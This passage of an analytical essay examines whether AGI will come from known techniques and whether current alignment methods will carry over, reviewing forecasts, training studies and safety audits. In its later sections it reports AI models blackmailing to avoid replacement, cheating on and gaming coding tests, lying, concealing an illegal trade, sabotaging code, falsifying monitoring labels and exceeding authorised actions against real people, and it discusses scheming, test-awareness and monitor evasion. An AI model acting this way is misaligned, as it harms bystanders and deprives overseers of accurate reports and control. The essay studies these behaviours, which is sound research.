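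Jha and colleagues want researchers to name the proxy so that others can examine the step from it to the ideal, while the second critic thinks researchers often take this step without good evidence. Both criticisms concern the experimental style and the transfer premise more than the word "prosaic", which the second critic doesn't use. They apply equally to researchers who expect AGI to need a new theory of intelligence but still draw conclusions about AGI from tests on today's models.

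## Is AGI being built without fundamentally new ideas?

Nobody can judge the construction hypothesis without first choosing a date after which ideas count as "qualitatively new". An idea that was new in 2016 may be standard by 2026.

### The cut-off date

In December 2025 a researcher complained in an online post that there was no good name for what AI companies were building. The researcher wrote that "large language models" had fitted a couple of years earlier but no longer quite did, and that "prosaic AI systems" was accurate but too wordy. A commenter suggested shortening it to "prosaic AI", but noted that if the term means AI made by scaling up known techniques, every technique becomes prosaic as soon as it stops being new.

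The commenter suggested adding the year to the term, as in "2025!Prosaic AI", or the exact day if the year was too coarse. If AI progress became explosively fast, people could add the time too. The researcher still disliked the word because it has no connection to how the systems work, and didn't want to end up talking about "the models previously known as prosaic".

The problem is worse for a forecast than for a name, because without a fixed date for deciding which techniques are known, no AGI could count against the construction hypothesis. Suppose somebody discovers a new theory of planning in 2035 and uses it to build an AGI, and by 2037 students are learning the theory in their first year. Anyone who then asks whether the AGI relies only on known techniques will have to answer yes, even though the theory was new when the AGI was built.

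The same commenter dated Christiano's definition to 2018, but Christiano wrote it in 2016 and republished it in 2018. The difference matters because researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind language models, in 2017. If the hypothesis is about techniques known by November 2018, an AGI made of transformers poses no difficulty for it. With a starting date of November 2016, defending the hypothesis would require arguing that the transformer wasn't a qualitatively new idea.

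There is a fairly good argument that AGI is being built without fundamentally new ideas. Christiano's 2016 sketch of a prosaic AGI already included attention, the mechanism that transformers are built around. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that many researchers had already identified attention as a way to train networks faster and pass information along longer sequences. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has explained to Patel how people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did. If Douglas is right, the ingredients were available by 2015. He is judging in hindsight, though, when it is easier to see how the ingredients fit together.

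The date after which an idea counts as new depends on why someone is asking. Christiano's forecast should be judged from November 2016, when he made it. A researcher choosing a project in December 2026 wants to know whether AGI will need anything that people don't have now, and should count from today. If AGI turns out to be a larger version of current systems, it will have needed no fundamentally new ideas after December 2026, but whether Christiano was right will still depend on how new the inventions of the past ten years were.

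### Five steps since 2016

Five developments account for most of the difference between the AI of 2016 and that of 2026:

- *Transformers* are networks that use attention to relate every part of a text to the other parts.
- *Large-scale text pretraining* means training a network to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the internet.
- *RLHF* trains the result further on human ratings.
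- *Reinforcement learning on checkable answers* has a model write out its reasoning and rewards it if the final answer passes a test, for example if a program runs correctly.
- *Tool-using agents* are models connected to ordinary software, such as a web browser, which they use repeatedly until a task is done.

Whether any of these was an idea about how intelligence works depends on how strictly one reads the phrase. Read strictly, it covers only advances in understanding, such as a theory that explains why some procedure produces thought. A looser reading also includes any general method that made machines much better at thinking across many subjects, even if its inventors wanted something narrower and nobody can explain why it works so well. The table treats a technique as known if researchers had shown that it worked by the end of the cut-off year.

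| Step | 2016 cut-off | 2020 cut-off | 2025 cut-off | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (2017) | New | Known | Known | Engineering | Idea |
| Large-scale text pretraining (2018–2020) | New | Known | Known | Engineering | Idea |
| RLHF for neural networks (2017) | New | Known | Known | Engineering | Engineering |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers (2024) | New for language models, known for games | New for language models, known for games | Known | Engineering | Idea |
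| Tool-using agents (from about 2021) | New | New | Known | Engineering | Engineering |

Current AI is prosaic on the strict reading, whatever the cut-off date. On the loose reading, it contains three new ideas if the cut-off is 2016, one if it is 2020, and none if it is 2025.

Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that two of the methods began as narrow fixes and turned out to be general, which is the reason for the "idea" entries. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it also proved good at predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models, which learn from checkable answers, on school mathematics and simple coding, and these models now help in many other fields. RLHF and tools made models far more useful, but mostly by helping them use abilities they already had.

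Text pretraining is the hardest case to classify. In 2016 few people expected that a network trained only to guess the next word would learn translation, programming and some medicine. This is a surprising fact about where intelligence can come from, and someone could reasonably call it a new idea even on the strict reading. The best reason not to call it one is that Christiano's definition left room for discoveries about which approach works. Language models are such a discovery, and researchers still can't say much about why they work so well.

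A commenter in the December 2025 discussion defined prosaic AI more strictly, as systems built by scaling up deep learning "rather than novel architectural insights". If novelty is measured from 2016, the transformer is a novel architecture, so no current language model is prosaic by that definition. But this differs from Christiano's claim, which allowed for a lot of new engineering, including details of network design.

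*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives some idea of what the engineering consisted of. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a publicly available recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models with different combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better text had the same effect as using 12 times as much computing power, and better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were largely independent, so their combined effect was equivalent to using roughly 44 times as much.

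The improvements in training text and training recipes involved nothing resembling a theory of intelligence. The text improved mostly because developers collected more of it and filtered it better. The recipes improved through many technical changes, for instance to how training adjusts the weights and how the network keeps track of word order.

Patel and Han warn that their result understates the value of work on models, because much of that work was meant to stop very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small runs can't show. The experiment also starts with the recipe for GPT-2, a transformer trained on text, so it supports the view that progress after 2019 was engineering but can't show whether the two biggest steps before that were engineering too.

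### Did reinforcement learning do most of the work?

Christiano expected a prosaic AGI that outperformed people to come mainly from reinforcement learning. But for several years, models such as GPT-3 got nearly all their ability from predicting human writing, and companies added a little reinforcement learning afterwards to make them helpful.

Models are still trained in the same two stages. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A model first learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest.

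The later stage of training has mattered much more since 2024. The standard measure of the earlier stage is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

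How the work divides between the stages depends on how one measures it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes attributes about 99 per cent of a language model's competence to imitating people. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, illustrates this with admittedly made-up figures for the chance that a model produces a correct answer to a difficult mathematical problem:

- Before any training, the chance is one in 10⁵⁰.
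- After pretraining, it is 0.1 per cent.
- After training on human or AI feedback, it is 1 per cent.
- After reinforcement learning on checkable answers, it is 30 per cent.

Pretraining multiplies the chance of success by 10⁴⁷, and everything after it by only 300. Counted in factors of ten, pretraining accounts for 47 of about 49.5, or 95 per cent. But a mathematician who wants a proof will care much more about the step from 1 per cent to 30, which turns a model that almost always fails into a useful one. Both measures are valid, and Christiano's expectation fails on one and does rather well on the other.

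Reinforcement learning appears to play a growing role in training, judging by spending on computing power. In the first reasoning models, it added perhaps 1 per cent to the cost of training. In July 2025, a chart that xAI showed at the launch of its Grok 4 model suggested that reinforcement learning was using about as much computing power as pretraining.

In October 2025 one analyst concluded from this that the easy gains were nearly over. When reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much computing power as pretraining, ten times more of it raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 units. Once the two use the same amount, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11. Reinforcement learning also gives poor returns. Going from 20 to 80 per cent on a test of competition mathematics seemed to require about 10,000 times more of it, whereas letting a model think 100 times longer had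 a similar effect. The analyst believed pretraining had stalled as well, and so expected progress from added computing power to slow.

Pretraining had not stalled by November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) drew the conclusion in his title from the same figures. The figures come from a single company and measure how well its models predict its own code, so other kinds of text may show a different pattern.

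In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the default explanation for a sudden improvement like this should be ordinary research, not a fundamentally new idea. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, so improvements accumulated unused. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once, and ran several larger training runs on computing power it already had. Although gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, it seems right to treat it as the default. But AI companies keep their best methods secret, so outsiders can't rule out a new idea that nobody has announced.

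Christiano's guess about reinforcement learning was about which mix of existing techniques would produce AGI. A system that used those techniques in different proportions would be just as prosaic. The proportions matter more for whether people can align such a system.

### What current systems can do

The construction hypothesis is about a system that doesn't exist yet, so current systems are evidence about it only to the extent that they are getting close to AGI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a test of how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other leading models.

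A sixteenfold rise in just over a year is strong evidence that the current approach still had much room to improve in late 2025. But the best model still falls short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten, so it isn't an AGI in the sense of doing roughly the full range of intellectual work. One participant in the December 2025 discussion preferred to call Claude and GPT-5 AGIs already, because they are generally capable even where they aren't very good. Under that definition, AGI already exists and the only remaining dispute is about cut-off dates.

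The results in mathematics are more dramatic. In 2023, Patel recalls, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers. Their proof, written in a language that a computer can check, originally ran to 17.4 million lines. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

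These results remove one reason to doubt the construction hypothesis, that systems trained on human text can only recombine what people have already worked out. Another reason remains. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. This is a good reply about how useful AI will be, but an AGI would have to do all of a mathematician's job, including deciding what is worth proving.

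Patel also thinks that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but it can't edit his videos. Reinforcement learning can reward answers that can be checked, and nobody has written a program that can tell whether a video is well edited. This gap is therefore what we would expect if current training methods are powerful but incomplete.

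### How soon people expect AGI

A year earlier Patel was more sceptical about the recipe. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he described companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He thought this approach was doomed if anyone was close to a system that learns as people do, because such a system, like an office worker, wouldn't need a special practice environment for each new program.

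Until recently, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November 2026, he announced that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. He argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because companies mainly want methods that measurably work and don't care about theory for its own sake. He adds that progress in deep learning over the past 15 years hasn't needed much new theory.

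His argument therefore contains a version of the construction hypothesis. If AI research mostly consists of combining known ideas and testing them persistently, then AI systems that are good at this can do the research that remains before AGI. The weak point is the inference from past progress to future progress. Deep learning has needed little theory so far, which is some evidence that it will need little to reach AGI, but the remaining problems may be the ones that trial and error couldn't solve.

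Patel also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in speed within a year, mostly because of its use of AI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that explanation. In a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing thread of short posts, he notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that nobody then credited AI assistants. Anthropic's models show a single jump of similar size in late 2025, which could be the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, the jump came from a technique already in the table, and there is less reason to expect AI-driven research to keep accelerating.

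In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took the other side, puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His main doubt is about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research without more computing power or new real-world data. He accepts that this could happen but doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it would last.

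Christiano is closer to Kokotajlo. He told Patel that on the current trajectory there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano describes much the same world he might have described in 2016. Even the timing isn't far from Christiano's 2016 guess that there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years.

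None of these forecasts is directly about the construction hypothesis, and Erdil didn't base his later date on the lack of a theory of intelligence. But if AGI arrives in 2040, people will have had 14 more years to think of something new, which is longer than the period the table covers. The later AGI arrives, the less likely it is to be built with only the techniques of 2025.

A short forecast supports the hypothesis less strongly now than it did in 2016, when Christiano made this argument, because the number of years may no longer indicate how much research will be done. If AI systems did ten years' worth of research in one, a fundamentally new idea that would otherwise have appeared in 2037 could appear in 2028. Kokotajlo expects such a speed-up to remove some of today's limitations, including how much data models need to learn. Lorica says that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,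 thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

An AGI that depended on a fundamentally new idea would not be prosaic, even if an earlier AI system produced the idea. But that earlier system could itself be prosaic. People would then have to deal with a system powerful enough to redesign AI before the AGI existed, and Christiano's reasons for preparing early would fully apply to the earlier system.

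### The case for a missing algorithm

Byrnes gives the most developed case that the current approach will not produce AGI. He expects AGI to need a learning algorithm that nobody has invented yet. His argument starts from the fact that human societies invented language, science and technology with nobody to copy. He thinks the brain achieves this with algorithmic tricks that language models lack, and that a future "brain-like" AGI will use the same tricks.

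Byrnes thinks models lack them because of how pretraining works. When the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the model more likely to write "a" in the same place, so seeing something done turns directly into doing it. This doesn't happen in people, who can watch someone join a queue, understand exactly why, and feel no urge to join it. In his account, people act on plans they want to carry out, and those wants ultimately come from rewards. Copying gives a model people's abilities without the process by which people acquired them.

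The AGI Byrnes expects would still be a kind of machine learning. He places it in the same broad family as MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games through reinforcement learning while building its own model of how each game worked. Like the system in Christiano's original sketch, it would learn almost entirely through reinforcement learning. But Byrnes expects a much bigger change than the arrival of transformers. If he is right, AGI will need a qualitatively new idea on either reading, counting from any date up to now, and the construction hypothesis is false.

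The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against part of this. A model that proves what no human could prove is doing more than repeating what people would write, even if it learned most of the necessary skills by imitation. Byrnes allowed for this in 2025, when he said his 99 per cent figure might stop being true if companies did enough reinforcement learning on checkable answers. He can also point out that mathematicians had already stated the problems and that a computer can check the proofs. Founding a science requires noticing that there is a problem, and no current result shows AI doing that on its own for years at a time.

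Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, offered a different version of the doubt. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his view that research drove progress from 2012 until 2020, that scaling then took over for about five years, and that the field would return to research in 2026. His main complaint, which the Dwarkesh Podcast used as the interview's tagline, was that models generalise dramatically worse than people do.

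The claim about scaling now looks wrong, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than ever before. The claim about research is harder to judge. If gw is right, two years of accumulated research helped produce that fall, but the research was ordinary. The complaint about generalisation is still persuasive, because a person can learn video editing from a few weeks of work and a colleague's comments.

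Some people expected a long wait without thinking that a new idea was missing. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the same podcast that AGI was a decade away, but called the remaining problems tractable. His view is consistent with the construction hypothesis.

The construction hypothesis is much more plausible now than when Christiano wrote, given a 2016 cut-off and the strict reading, which is closer to what he meant. The techniques of 2016 and their descendants have gone further than most people expected, and each time somebody identified a limit, ordinary engineering raised it. Anyone who gave the hypothesis a 10 per cent probability in 2016 should now give it a good deal more. The strong form, that AGI will certainly be prosaic, remains unproven, because nobody has built an AGI and current systems still lack some of the abilities Byrnes would predict they lack.

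### How much credit would Christiano's forecast earn?

Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10 per cent. If they do, the credit he deserves depends on what others predicted, because a standard way to compare forecasters is by the probability each gave to what happened.

Suppose three people made forecasts in 2016. Anna gave prosaic AGI a 1 per cent chance, Ben gave it 10 per cent and Carla gave it 50 per cent. If people build it, someone who had trusted all three equally beforehand should divide that trust in the ratio 1 to 10 to 50, which leaves Ben with about 16 per cent of it and Carla with 82 per cent.

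Anna, Ben and Carla gave probabilities of 99, 90 and 50 per cent to AGI needing a fundamentally new idea. If it does, comparing those probabilities would put Anna slightly ahead of Ben, and both well ahead of Carla. Ben's forecast was cautious, so he can't lose much by it or gain as much as Carla can.

Christiano is in Ben's position, except that his "more than 10 per cent" is a lower limit. He may privately have thought the chance was 30 per cent, which would deserve three times as much credit, but a forecaster can claim credit only for the number he committed to. If AGI were built without fundamentally new ideas, that would show he was much closer to the truth than people who dismissed the possibility, but not that he predicted it.

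## Do well-behaved models show that prosaic AGI can be aligned?

People who accept the feasibility claim often point out that current language models usually behave well. But the claim also requires that current methods will work on much stronger models, and that nobody will need a deeper theory of intelligence to supplement them. Several researchers who train these models accept that the models behave well but doubt that the same methods will be enough later.

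### What Christiano and Yudkowsky expected

In 2019 Christiano thought that AI resembling current systems would be easier to align than MIRI expected. Still, he told AI Impacts that prosaic AI was about as bad for alignment as things could have turned out, because people would develop it with so much trial and error. But he saw several ways to escape disaster, which he called "saving throws". There might be no serious problem, people might cope with it just by trying, theorists might solve it beforehand, or people might decide not to build something that would destroy what they value. If three of these were independent and each had even odds of working, the risk of all three failing would be one in eight. Christiano conceded that they were partly linked, since a society too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to build the dangerous system.

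Christiano answered MIRI's comparison with evolution with an analogy to animal breeding. He thought a breeder who set out to produce a docile, friendly animal slightly cleverer than a human might well succeed. MIRI's researchers replied that the animal wouldn't stay friendly if its intelligence or circumstances changed radically. Christiano didn't see why it had to stay friendly through such changes, as long as it would help breed a friendly animal that was slightly cleverer still.

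In a comment on a summary of Christiano's research, Yudkowsky explained where he thought they differed, warning that he was partly guessing at Christiano's views. He expected training to produce something close to what people asked for, with odd exceptions that he called "squiggles". For example, an image-recognition network can mislabel a photograph after changes that nobody would notice. He thought a powerful AI would often run into its own exceptions, because a plan that achieves something very difficult looks unlike the ordinary behaviour the AI learned from.

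Yudkowsky's other main point was that deferring to people is unnatural for a mind. He compared it to believing that 51, which is 3 × 17, is prime. A very intelligent machine could conceivably believe this and be otherwise sane, but it would have to keep the belief separate from everything else it knew about arithmetic. Training a system on examples of what people would say if 51 were prime would be unlikely to produce such a machine, and the belief would become harder to maintain as the machine became more intelligent. He expected the same problems with training a machine to accept correction.

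Christiano replied that he didn't need a model to match exactly what people wanted. He hoped for one that never failed catastrophically, in a way that people couldn't recover from. Such a model could leave a very wide margin around dangerous actions. If it met strange situations, its developers could train it on those too. He agreed that this would break down if the model's mistake was to dismantle the mechanism for correcting mistakes.

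Evidence can bear on parts of this dispute, and Christiano gave examples in 2019. He said he would become more worried if an AI behaved nicely in order to betray people later "despite modest effort to prevent it". He also wanted to see how models generalise, and whether they pick up knowledge that their overseers lack and exploit it.

### Models that understand what people mean

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that to give a machine the goal of making people happy, a programmer would have to define happiness in code, and any slight error could be disastrous. The problem seemed close to hopeless. A writer who called alignment "proven tractable" in 2026 argues that language models have overturned this assumption, because a model trained on human text already captures the meaning of "happiness" well, so developers can state the goal in English.

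The writer's main historical example is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A little training on what users wanted helped users more than making the model over a hundred times larger. Anthropic then showed that a model could generate much of its own training material from a short list of written principles.

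Transformer's article on the new optimism, *No, alignment isn't solved*, reports that leading AI researchers were still debating in 2019 whether machines could ever learn human values. A program like AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing millions of games against itself, gave them little reason to expect that machines would.

Well-behaved models are real progress on getting values into a system. They suggest that the problem is tractable, but they don't show that it is solved. Developers must still choose good values, make sure nothing erases them, and get the system to apply them in new situations. Today's models also face the easiest version of the task, because they have little lasting memory and need to stay aligned only until a conversation ends.

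A pessimist can accept all of this, since understanding what people want is different from trying to do it. Yudkowsky's doubt about deference applies equally to a machine that knows exactly what "deference" means.

### More reinforcement learning, better behaviour

The results of greatly increasing reinforcement learning give a more direct reason for optimism. In early 2025, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, was worried enough to write an internal memo. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of the new models would blackmail someone in a test to avoid being replaced. Leike says the memo "didn't age well" in *Alignment is not solved*, which he wrote after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 that November.

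Leike's best evidence is automated auditing. One AI model gets a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to provoke the target model into misbehaving. A separate model then judges the result. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the Claude models from May, and Opus 4.5 did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available, and says they match users' impressions.

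Another optimist went further in late 2025, arguing that alignment was happening by default. In one experiment, a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade and concealed it from its manager. The optimist thought the model had inferred that its manager wanted this, and pointed out that the model stopped when the instructions clearly ruled out insider trading. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a detector for signs of lying inside the network, and its rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 per cent. Models still sometimes earned reward by cheating, but less than the optimist would have expected from so much reinforcement learning.

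Readers disagreed sharply about the facts. One complained that models lied to them every day, inventing quotations and insisting they were real. Another thought this was more like a person fumbling a story than deliberate deceit. The more damaging reply cited Anthropic's own figures, which showed that Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35 per cent of the time, even when the instructions asked it to say if a task was infeasible. The model can't have misunderstood its instructions, since they covered exactly this case.

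One critic, who had grown more pessimistic over the year, blamed reinforcement learning itself. The critic argued that rewarding a model for results on long tasks makes it hard to specify everything it mustn't do along the way, and that each available safety tool reduces the problem only a little. Another predicted that further training would gradually remove the apparent guilt some models show about cheating, because they learned it from the human text they were first trained on.

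The audits are nevertheless evidence against the prediction that more reinforcement learning always makes models behave worse. Companies increased it throughout 2025, and by the best measure they had, their models behaved better at the end of the year than in the middle.

### Would anyone notice hidden misalignment?

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, describes the absence of significant scheming as perhaps the best news so far. If models don't pursue secret goals of their own, developers can use one model to monitor another, so supervision can extend beyond what people can check themselves. The optimist who thought alignment was happening by default similarly argued that models weren't yet clever enough to hide a plot in the reasoning they write out before answering, and that nobody had seen one plotting to take over the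 world.

One reply was that a system can begin to pursue power only once it is capable enough to see that power is useful. A chess program starts steering towards good endgames only once it can recognize them. On this view, today's models don't scheme partly because they aren't capable enough, so their behavior is weak evidence about an AGI. A commenter on Barak's article added that researchers who worry about scheming had always expected it to appear later, in more capable models.

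Others objected that Barak was measuring only the misalignment people had detected. Companies train away the faults they can see, so a model will look aligned whether or not it is. Barak thought monitoring was good enough to limit the gap between observed and actual alignment. They claimed only that nobody could reliably tell whether current models were secretly hostile.

Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret when models notice they are being tested. Leike has some evidence that such awareness wasn't the main explanation for the improvement in 2025. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found a set of training data that made the model much more aware of tests, and removed it. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. If awareness had been producing most of the good behaviour, reducing it should have made the behaviour worse. But the finished model also differed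 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of awareness, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

The argument from written reasoning has since weakened. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The absence of plots in a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence that it has none if the model does more of its thinking without writing it out, though neither finding shows that a model is hiding anything.

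Barak also doubts that alignment is improving fast enough. A model can be better aligned than its predecessor and still do more damage if people trust it with more tasks. Suppose people give a model 1,000 consequential tasks a day and it gets 1 per cent of them badly wrong, making ten serious mistakes. A better model might go wrong half as often, but if people give it 10,000 such tasks a day, it will make 50 serious mistakes.

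### What carries over from training?

The most informative experiments on this question are in *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). The paper examines why Claude models had chosen blackmail in the 2025 tests, and which kinds of training would stop such behaviour in general. The experiments used three invented dilemmas in which an AI with a strong goal could pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Without further training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average.

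The obvious remedy, training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI had behaved well, helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better if the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethical obligations. The most efficient training used conversations in which a person, not the AI, faced the dilemma and asked for advice. The amounts of text below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

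| Training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Before training, the team had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When they skipped this step, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

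Training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, whereas the model that had learned to give advice did best overall in those audits. A developer who looked only at the three tests would have thought the two approaches worked equally well.

Anthropic had already released a model with this weakness. Blackmail and similar misconduct fell to almost nothing starting with Sonnet 4.5, which Leike cites as evidence that simple interventions work. Kutasov and colleagues explain that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* was describing cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor AI.

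Other results from the same experiments are more encouraging. Training a model on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably, cut its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety training also helped, even though the model never needed to use them. The researchers think Claude's earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when the model had to act on its own, it reverted to behaving like the AIs in the fiction it was trained on.

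These experiments partly support the transfer premise because good behaviour carried over between very different situations, though only within models of roughly the same ability. The team worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and has no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, though Anthropic has used them on every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvement. The team describes aligning superintelligent AI as "still an unsolved problem".

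The benefits survived further reinforcement learning, but that training used tasks meant to make the model harmless, which were the ones most likely to help. Training the model for a long time to win at something, with no reward for restraint, would be a harder test. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a project in which AI agents devised the fixes, didn't include that test either.

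By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team was describing alignment training less hopefully. Lindsey writes that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some training carried over and some didn't, but it suggests that after seven more months of work, training still didn't carry over reliably.

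A test by the UK AI Security Institute that July had shown how much a model's conduct can differ from its judgement. Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond what the testers had authorised, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute then recreated the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often went ahead even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. It also found similar results in models from other companies.

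In May, teaching a model to give good advice had made it act better, but here a model could give the right answer and still do the wrong thing. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model that understands human values won't necessarily act on them, though much of the optimism rests on that understanding. Newer models behaved better in the same situation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

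### How far should good behaviour change anyone's mind?

The evidence shows that current models usually behave well, but their failures are serious and sometimes hard to predict. Even some of the most worried researchers agree. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he remains very worried about future ones. He says it would be a close choice between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would each reach after ideal reflection, and that he would probably choose Claude's.

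His position is consistent because people who expect the methods to fail on much stronger models didn't all expect them to fail on today's. Suppose good behaviour from today's models was 90 per cent likely if current methods will work on AGI, and 60 per cent likely if they won't. Seeing it should then multiply the odds that they will work by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Someone who had given them a one-in-three chance of working should now give them about 43 per cent. A pessimist who had been sure that models would be treacherous by now should raise their estimate much more.

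Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment makes no further progress. Going from the middle of the first range to the middle of the second requires evidence about 12 times as likely if humanity survives as if it doesn't. Good behaviour in models that people can still mostly supervise seems unlikely to be such strong evidence.

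Leike draws a more limited conclusion from the good behavior of current models. He says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read what their models produce and tell whether it is any good. When they no longer can, improving a model will be like trying to raise its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising difficult tasks with no clear right answer, despite spending much of the year on it.

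He is optimistic because he thinks people can avoid that problem. They need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, then let it work out how to align its successors. This is Christiano's breeding argument, applied to a research assistant instead of an animal. Claude already writes nearly all of the team's research code.

Yudkowsky objected that the first step in the breeding argument is too large. He argued that a person of average intelligence couldn't design an aligned genius in a thousand years, so the first model in the chain would already have to be very clever, and therefore dangerous if its training had gone slightly wrong. Leike's plan has fared better than this suggests, since models now do a good deal of research without visibly trying to sabotage it. But the plan still needs somebody to notice when the research is subtly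 mistaken.

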